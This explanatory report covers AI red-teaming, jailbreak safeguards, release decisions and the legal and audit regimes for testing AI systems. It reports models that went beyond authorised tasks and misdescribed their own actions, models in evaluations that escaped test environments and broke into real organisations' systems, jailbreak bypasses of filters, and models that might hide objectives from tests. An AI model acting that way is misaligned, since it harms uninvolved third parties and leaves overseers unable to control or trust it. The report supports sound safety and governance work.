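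Anthropic highlights a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, but its own comparison puts the old design at 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The reduction in computation is much larger. It comes mainly from a first check that needs very little computation because it uses the guarded model's internal activity, and that sends only about 5.5% of exchanges to a full filter. Anthropic found that this check and a language-model filter make less similar mistakes than two language-model filters do, so they are less likely to both miss the same attack.

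The paid red-teamers made half a million queries without finding a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but experts working outside the paid programme did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools. An attacker who gets past the filter may still receive worse help than the model normally gives. Two attacks of the kind that had worked on the old design cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

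The record suggests that testing lowered the risk from these models. Red-teamers found a structural weakness, and engineers changed the structure. Bypasses then became rarer without an increase in refusals, though how much rarer is still uncertain.

### What outside testers have found

Anthropic produced those figures about its own product. Independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. The comparison covers only two models and certain kinds of malicious request, and AISI's testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

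In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work with the leading laboratories, Davies credits targeted investment, rather than greater capability, with making newer models harder to break. Across models, capability benchmark scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. That supports the idea that repairs make the difference, but it doesn't distinguish repairs prompted by AISI's tests from those developers would have made anyway.

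The improvements are also uneven. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak for less than about $14,000. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs differed by more than a factor of 100. An attacker who needs only one capable model will choose the cheapest to break. A developer can therefore measure a large fall in misuse of its own model while total misuse hardly changes.

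### Releases that tests stopped or limited

Sometimes a developer can't repair a fault in time and has to choose between releasing the model anyway, limiting it and holding it back. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking and did not always describe its own actions accurately. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had also become more persistent in completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The evaluations were not identified, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra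 Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

This is one of the clearest examples of a test changing a decision, but the effect on risk is harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after announcing the delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the model's business skills and says that OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. It doesn't report whether the new model did better on the two evaluations, so it's unclear whether the test prevented harm or only delayed it by a few weeks.

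OpenAI has not published a failure rate above which it would hold a model back for going out of scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that GPT-6 Astra also went out of scope, by attacking outsiders in simulations that AISI ran before the model's release. OpenAI released it anyway, perhaps because customers' versions keep the filters that AISI had switched off.

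OpenAI responded to the risk of hacking by restricting access. According to The Next Web, it had delayed GPT-6 Astra in August because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level of its scale. When the model came out in September, only a small group of testers was to get its full hacking functions, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a similar restriction in November on a specialised model, which went only to vetted customers. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a capability, and it works even against attacks that nobody has discovered. It won't stop a criminal who has taken over a vetted customer's account.

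Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a pause by one company may send its customers to a less careful one. But the pledge had committed Anthropic in advance to act on a test result. Without it, the "share acted on" in the formula depends on what managers decide at the time, possibly just before a rival's launch.

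Managers still sometimes decide to wait. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian summary of an Axios investigation, reports that Anthropic postponed a stage of training to strengthen safety, and that OpenAI's new safety requirements may delay releases. Neither company has announced a general halt. Anthropic also points out that a model still poses risks when it is kept inside the company. Staff may run it with more access and fewer filters than any customer would have, so a decision not to release should come with limits on internal use.

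### When the test does the damage

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its evaluations had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 past runs in which its own models might have reached the internet, and found that in six of them the models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

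In the exercises, the models were told to break into fictional companies and that there was no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reports. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published harmful software online, and it ran on 15 real systems.

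Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, a low rate that can still produce incidents when there are many runs. The average isn't a reliable forecast either, because four of the six runs involved the same organisation and all six involved one partner's test environments. Still, each additional test is another chance of harm to people who never agreed to take part. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

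Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and the open connection supports that view. But in all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer model stopped when it realised the same thing. This is encouraging, but Anthropic rightly warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

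The models were running without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions, because the tests were meant to measure what they could do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. A capability test therefore removes protection just when the testers know least about the model, so the test environment has to provide that protection instead. Anthropic suggests checking every route to the internet before starting, watching the runs as they happen, and telling the model exactly which systems it may touch. Exame reports that Anthropic has since suspended some tests that gave models internet access. In October, the AI Security Institute described security changes to its own evaluations. Cutting the connection makes a test less realistic, so the failure rate it produces may be further from the rate in use.

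### Is red-teaming for show?

Some researchers doubt that much red-teaming changes anything. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared published exercises and found that they often had a vague purpose and differed in what they tested, who did the testing and what decisions followed. They concluded that red-teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but don't protect anyone. Majumdar and colleagues make a similar complaint in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, that red-teamers no longer question the plan itself. For example, the email company's red team might report a 3% success rate every quarter without anyone asking why an AI agent can pay a new supplier.

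Companies that run these programmes reply that they don't claim to prove safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It aims to find the serious ones before criminals do, and to make the rest take a lot of effort. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, although thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the arrangement weaker than what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

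The critics are right about reports that offer testing effort as evidence. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of computing time searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but a reader can't infer from that number the failure rate or what OpenAI changed as a result. The critics would be wrong to say that red-teaming never has an effect, since Anthropic redesigned its filters because of it and OpenAI held back a model after internal tests. The companies chose to publish these cases, though, and nobody knows how many other findings led to no changes.

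### When a test counts as a control

The email company could list regular red-teaming among its controls if it met these conditions:

- It decides before the test which results will lead to which actions, and gives a named person the authority to act. For example, if more than 5% of attacks succeed, the agent stops paying new suppliers that day.
- The red team can find weaknesses that the company has deliberately planted in a copy of the agent.
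- After each repair, it retests the version in service with attacks that nobody used in the repair, and also counts how many genuine invoices the new filter blocks.
- The test environment cannot send a real payment or reach anyone else's systems.

The company should also avoid counting the benefit twice. If a repair lowers the attack success rate from 3% to 2%, the residual risk calculation already includes that improvement. Subtracting a further amount because the company has a red team would count it again.

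Repeated testing can also lower risk by reducing how long new faults last. Suppose a supplier's update weakens the filter and raises the company's losses from $600 to $3,000 a day. If the company tests once a quarter, the fault will last about 45 days on average before a test finds it and will cost an extra $109,000. If it tests weekly, the fault will last three and a half days on average and cost an extra $8,400. Both figures depend on the test always finding the fault and somebody restoring the old filter the same day.

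## What do laws, standards and supervisors require, and what can they check?

None of the main AI laws and standards sets a limit on how often the bank's chatbot may fail. Some require companies to test their systems, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or keep monitoring after release, and a few require an outsider to check the work. When a rule calls for a numerical limit, the company usually chooses it.

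Legal duties depend on the type of AI system. The EU AI Act sets its most detailed duties for high-risk systems, which are used for listed purposes such as hiring or credit assessment, or are part of products such as medical devices. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, like the one behind the bank's chatbot. The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Illinois, California and New York regulate the developers of frontier models, which their laws define by the computing power used to train them. The table compares these laws with voluntary standards, two Californian bills, and US rules for banks and medical devices.

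| Instrument | Testing | Limit on failures | Residual risk | After release | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Required | Developer sets thresholds before testing | Developer must judge it acceptable | Monitoring required | Only for some uses |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Required, including adversarial testing | None | Developer must assess and mitigate risks | Developer must report serious incidents | Commission may test the model |
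| EU code of practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Yes | Developer defines risk tiers | Developer must judge it acceptable | Yes | Usually |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) | Recommended | None | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Listed as a control | None | Management must accept it | Yes | Optional certificate |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audit from January 2028) | Developer describes its own assessments | Developer sets capability thresholds | Developer reviews safeguards before release | Developer must report serious incidents | Annual audit |
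| California SB 53; New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in Illinois | As in Illinois | As in Illinois | As in Illinois | No audit |
| California SB 813 (bill) | Left to private certifiers | Left to certifiers | Left to certifiers | Left to certifiers | Optional certificate |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | No | No | No | No | Would register auditors |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Signatories promise internal controls | No binding limit | No binding duty | No binding duty | Signatories promise an external auditor |
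| US bank guidance (not binding) | Recommended | None | Left to the bank | Recommended | Bank supervisors |
| US medical device rules | Depends on the device | Case by case | FDA weighs benefits against risks | Manufacturer must report serious harm | FDA, before sale, for many devices |

The bank's chatbot falls outside most of these rules. Answering questions about accounts is not on the EU's high-risk list, the US bank guidance excludes generative AI, and the state laws apply to the model's developer, not the bank. Privacy law can still penalize the bank after a disclosure, but no rule in the table requires it to measure how often disclosures happen.

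### High-risk systems in the European Union

Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a residual risk statement like the email company's. The developer of a high-risk system has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and add safeguards. The developer then has to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

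Suppose the bank builds a program that scores loan applications, which is on the high-risk list. Before testing, it decides that the program may wrongly reject at most 3% of creditworthy applicants. In a test on 100 creditworthy applicants, the program rejects one. The estimated rate is 1%, which is within the limit, but the upper confidence bound is 4.7%, which is above it. Article 9 doesn't settle which of these figures the bank should compare with its limit, how many applicants it should test, or whether 3% was a reasonable limit. Technical standards could answer some of these questions, and delays in writing them were a main reason the EU postponed the rules.

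Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its instructions for use must state its accuracy and the measure used. The system must also resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour, for instance with inputs designed to cause errors. A developer can hardly show this without adversarial testing, but it does not have to publish an attack success rate. Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to use the findings in the Article 9 risk assessment.

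For most uses on the high-risk list, developers check their own compliance. An independent body must do the check for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside inspection, such as many medical devices. National authorities can demand the developer's documents and, if those are not enough, the source code.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most high-risk duties were due to start, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The National Law Review explains that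 the first date covers credit assessment and the second covers medical devices. The bank could therefore run its loan program for another year without having to write down an acceptable failure rate.

### General-purpose models and the Commission's powers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

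Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the model for large-scale harms, such as help with biological weapons, so this testing cannot replace testing the bank's chatbot. Unlike Article 9, Article 55 does not explicitly require a judgement that the residual risk is acceptable.

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must decide whether a model's risk is acceptable before they release it. They define tiers of risk in advance and choose the boundaries between them. The tiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, hacking, and harmful manipulation. Developers then test the model and allow a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. They also report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The code calls for independent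 external evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without success.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if these are insufficient it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Its right of access extends to the source code, and no other instrument in the table gives a public authority such broad access to a general-purpose model. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

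### What an Illinois auditor has to check

The most demanding state law in the United States is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It covers catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The most extensive duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations.

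From January 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, at what thresholds a model's capabilities become dangerous, and how they decide whether safeguards are adequate. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and results and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but nothing requires them to give a failure rate.

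Each year, an independent auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

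How much the audit shows depends on what the developer's framework says. Suppose a framework allows release only if fewer than 5% of red-teaming campaigns succeed. The auditor can check whether the company ran the campaigns, counted the successes honestly and acted on the result. If the framework had set the limit at 50%, the same auditor could report full compliance for a far more dangerous model. The act does not require auditors to rerun the tests or judge whether the limit is low enough.

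Illinois still requires more than other states do. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, shows that California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act follow the same template. But only Illinois requires an independent audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says. Akerman, another law firm, points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks.

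Two Californian bills from 2025 proposed rules for the people and organisations that check AI systems. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and given developers of certified systems some protection in court. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. Certification could spread good testing practice quickly, but certifiers may be lenient to win customers.

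### Voluntary standards

In September 2026, the US president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce the accord, so it matters mainly if the companies publish what their auditors find.

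NIST's framework is also voluntary. It recommends testing before and after release, and involving assessors who did not build the system. Its main advantage is that it covers every kind of AI system, including the bank's chatbot.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a company must assess its AI risks, choose controls from a list that includes verification and monitoring (or justify leaving them out), and have its management formally accept the residual risk. An outside certifier then inspects the company's procedures. A certificate is evidence that somebody at the company decides how to test and signs off the result, but a certified company could still deploy a chatbot with a high failure rate.

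### Banks

Banks were validating statistical models long before they used chatbots. If a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, staff who did not build it can later count how many did. US regulators issued guidance on model validation in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. The new version, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers testing, checks on whether a model's design makes sense, comparison of its outputs with real outcomes, and products bought from suppliers.

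The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the OCC describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". It may therefore cover the bank's older credit-scoring model, but it does not cover the chatbot. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC says it will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, supervisors may still object when weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

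Most of the guidance would also work for generative AI, which it excludes. A bank can have someone independent test its chatbot, sample real conversations and check a supplier's claims. The exclusion is defensible if the aim is to avoid forcing unsuitable methods on banks, since a chatbot's answer often has no later outcome to compare it with. The regulators plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Until they say more, each bank has to decide for itself how much testing is enough.

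### Medical devices

Many medical devices need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale, so the regulator sees the test evidence first. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI devices for performance validation, a risk management plan and monitoring after release, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA has listed a final version among its planned documents and has again included AI in its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

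The FDA has finalised guidance on updates to AI devices, which the National Law Review says addresses the need to adjust them repeatedly. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make and the tests it will run on each one. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

Generative AI fits these procedures badly. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate devices that use it. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it assumes that nobody can test every input such a device might receive. The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. The device would first be tested on benchmarks of knowledge, communication and safety. It would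 then have to perform well in realistic conditions, for example while running alongside clinicians without affecting care, or in a clinical trial if the risk justified one.

The amount of evidence needed would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. A risk score that a doctor reviews would need less evidence than a program that prescribes drugs. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes another case from the paper, a device that decides whether patients need more urgent care. Such a device can send too few people to hospital or too many, and a single failure rate would not capture both errors.

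The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports. If a device fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, a test of 2,000 uses will probably find nothing, while a million uses a year would produce about 100 failures. Monitoring can therefore reveal what testing can't, but only at the expense of the patients involved. The trade looks reasonable where a clinician checks each output and mistakes are reversible, and much less so for a device that acts alone. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

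### The audit gap

A law can require evidence that no one can check. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines 21 instruments from 13 jurisdictions, including laws, voluntary standards, a vetoed Californian bill and developers' own safety policies. For each, it compares the model access needed to verify the safety claims with the access outside evaluators usually get, and calls the shortfall the audit gap.

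An evaluator with the lowest level of access can only send prompts and read the answers. The next level adds documents such as system cards. Above that, evaluators see some of the model's internal activity, and then its weights and training data. At the top, a state uses its legal authority to inspect whatever it needs. Most independent evaluators work at the two lowest levels, under agreements that developers enter voluntarily.

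Seth and Sankarapu rated 16 of the 21 instruments as partly verifiable and left one, a United Nations resolution, unrated. They rated three as needing access that evaluators do not currently have: SB 53, the EU's provisions on human oversight and conformity checks for high-risk systems, and the vetoed bill. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, got the best rating because most of its claims concern things an outsider can measure, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs.

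Seth and Sankarapu's central argument concerns claims that something is absent, such as when a regulator wants to know that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective whenever it is tested produces the same test record as a model that never had one, so even a million clean tests would not make a hidden objective any less likely. They accept that ordinary testing is often adequate for measurable properties such as a disclosure rate.

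The argument is sound, but the ratings are weaker evidence. The researchers checked only four instruments against official texts. They list the same access for SB 53 and Article 55 but give SB 53 a worse rating because they assume its reports must support claims such as the absence of hidden objectives. SB 53 requires only that developers describe how they assess catastrophic risk. The researchers also treat SB 53 as having no civil penalties, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's attorney general can seek them. The study appeared in May 2026, before the Commission gained its power to inspect models.

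To narrow the gap, Seth and Sankarapu propose that evaluators look inside the model, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In a 2025 experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at these rates, most of the alarms will be false if deception is rare, as with the bank's judge.

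They suggest a voluntary trial in which the developer backs a specific claim, such as that a model refuses requests for help with biological weapons, with three pieces of internal evidence:

- a probe that recognises when a prompt calls for a refusal
- an experiment showing which parts of the model the refusal depends on
- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training

An independent evaluator would reproduce the results on a secure computer, check them against minimum standards that the developer can't lower, and publish the outcome whether or not the model meets them. The method looks practical for models with up to about 70 billion weights, but not yet for the largest models. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train a model to pass the probe without making it safer, so they want the three kinds of evidence to agree.

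Another response is to limit the harm a hidden objective could do, for example by restricting the bank's chatbot to the logged-in customer's records. The bank then only has to show that the restriction holds even if the model tries to get around it, and testers can attack the restriction directly. Seth and Sankarapu reply that such evidence covers one deployment, while some laws concern the model itself. But the bank and its regulator are usually concerned with the deployment.

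### What developers disclose

Outsiders often can't check even the measurable claims, because developers leave out basic numbers. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a harmful behaviour. None of the documents reported how similar the trials were to one another, which readers need to know to work out how much information the test contains.

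The documents date from 2023 to May 2025 and come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some later disclosures are better. OpenAI, for example, reported 34 serious flags in 54,218 coding tasks, which is enough to calculate a confidence interval. Kaur's result is therefore a fair criticism of past practice but a poor estimate of how common the omission is now. The full audit has not yet been published.

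Exact numbers also make spot checks possible. Suppose a developer reports a failure rate of 0.1% and an outsider runs 1,000 trials. If the claim is true, the outsider should expect one failure and will see three or more about 8% of the time, so three failures would be only weak evidence against the claim. Five or more would occur only 0.4% of the time. A spot check of this size can expose a large misstatement but not a small one, and it works only if the outsider can use the same version of the system, the same kind of trial and the same judge.

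### The minimum a test report should contain

Kaur proposes a 22-field template and argues that developers already have the data to fill it in. That seems optimistic for some fields. For example, few developers appear to measure how often the test catches a model known to be unsafe. The template also has no field for the judge's error rates or for which safeguards were on. The shorter list below adds those and drops figures that a reader can calculate from the rest. The examples are invented results for the bank.

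| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| System | August version of the chatbot, with its instructions, account access and output filter on |
| Failure and threat model | Any detail of another customer's account; ordinary customers, no attackers |
| Trials | One conversation each, written by staff; one try per conversation |
| Exact counts | 4 failures in 2,000 conversations |
| Grouping | 80 situations with 25 wordings each; an interval that allows for the similarity |
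| Judge | Caught 90 of 100 known failures; wrongly flagged 3 of 1,000 acceptable answers |
| Known faults | Testers found 7 of 10 leaks planted in a copy |
| Harmless requests refused | 12 of 1,000 |
| Limits and other runs | Limit of 0.5%, set before testing; one earlier run abandoned after a software fault |
| Testers | Outside firm, fixed fee, no access to the model's weights; the bank could correct facts but not delete results |
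| Conclusion and expiry | Applies to English-speaking customers until the model, data access or filter changes |

For attacks, the report should also state the number of attempts per target and what the attackers knew. Almost none of this would help a criminal. A developer may have good reason to withhold the wording of a successful attack, but it can still disclose how many attacks it tried.

### Access, independence and payment

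Evaluators need access to the chatbot to check the bank's test result, and they need customers' conversations to check how often it fails in real use. Reviewing those conversations raises privacy problems, as any review of live traffic does. Evaluators who can only send prompts to a public service don't have the conversations and can't be sure that the version they are testing is the one in the report. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, which has far better access than most, could not confirm the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

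The Illinois act gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require auditors to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect trade secrets but make it harder for another auditor to check the work later. State officials receive only a redacted report.

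The act also bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Government institutes avoid this conflict because developers don't pay them, though an institute that relies on voluntary access still has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

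Company accounting has long had the same problem, and the United States responded with a public board that inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar body for AI. The body would set standards for auditors, accredit them, withdraw accreditation and impose fines. It could also have a second auditor with equal access repeat an audit, which would directly check the quality of the first.

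AI auditing is still a young profession. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews research on audits of whole AI systems. It holds that a real audit needs independent auditors, a set standard, and an examination of the system as a whole. More than two-thirds of the audits it covers split responsibility for evaluation among several parties, which makes it unclear who vouches for the result. Criteria varied widely, and over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals. The review concludes that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits. When the Illinois requirement begins in 2028, auditors will have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," but AI auditing has hardly any standards of its own.

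### Fixed limits or judgement?

The Illinois act sets numbers for computation (10^26 operations), revenue ($500 million), casualties (more than 50) and incident reporting (72 hours), but it does not specify a failure rate.

The best argument for adding a fixed limit is that managers judge risk differently when a launch is at stake. A company that has spent a year on a model, with a rival about to release its own, can usually find a reason to call the remaining risk acceptable. A fixed limit removes the temptation to do so and applies equally to every developer. It is also easier to enforce, because a regulator can more easily prove that 2% exceeds a 1% limit than that a safeguard was not "appropriate".

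The limit would have to apply to the upper confidence bound. Suppose the law required an observed failure rate below 1%. A developer could test a system with a true failure rate of 2% on only 50 prompts, and it would pass 36% of the time by producing no failures. If the law instead required 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need at least 299 trials without a failure, and the same system would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

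A developer could get around even this rule by repeating the test. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing, so a developer who tries ten fresh sets of 299 prompts and reports only the best one has a 40% chance of getting a pass. To prevent this, the law would have to require developers to register tests in advance, as Kaur recommends, and to report every run. The rule would also reject some good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials, and so of failing the test. Larger tests that allow a few failures would reject good systems less often, but they would cost more.

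People who prefer judgement to fixed limits point out that the same failure rate can matter more in one case than another. A 1% rate of disclosing bank statements is much more serious than a 1% rate of rude replies. A medical device that fails 1% of the time may still save lives if the alternative is no care. When a system is attacked, its failure rate also depends on the attackers' skill and persistence, so a developer could meet a fixed limit by hiring weak testers. If the law names a particular test, developers will train their models to pass it.

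A fixed limit on the failure rate would be close to useless for rare catastrophes, because no practical number of tests could show that a developer had met it. A regulator who set one would have to ban every model or accept inadequate evidence of compliance.

The two positions suit different kinds of failure. Where failures are fairly common and people agree on what counts as one, a sector's supervisor could reasonably set a numerical limit. Bank regulators, for example, could set a maximum disclosure rate for customer chatbots, require a minimum number of trials and keep the test set private. For catastrophic misuse, the law could set measurable requirements, such as how many hours of expert attack the safeguards must withstand and how quickly a developer must repair a breach, and leave the overall risk to judgement.

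For everything in between, letting the developer choose a threshold before testing, as Article 9 does, is sensible provided that outsiders can see the choice. If developers had to file their thresholds with a regulator before testing, they could not adjust them afterwards, and the regulator could question a lax one in time. An auditor like the one Illinois requires could then compare the filed threshold with the counts in the test report.
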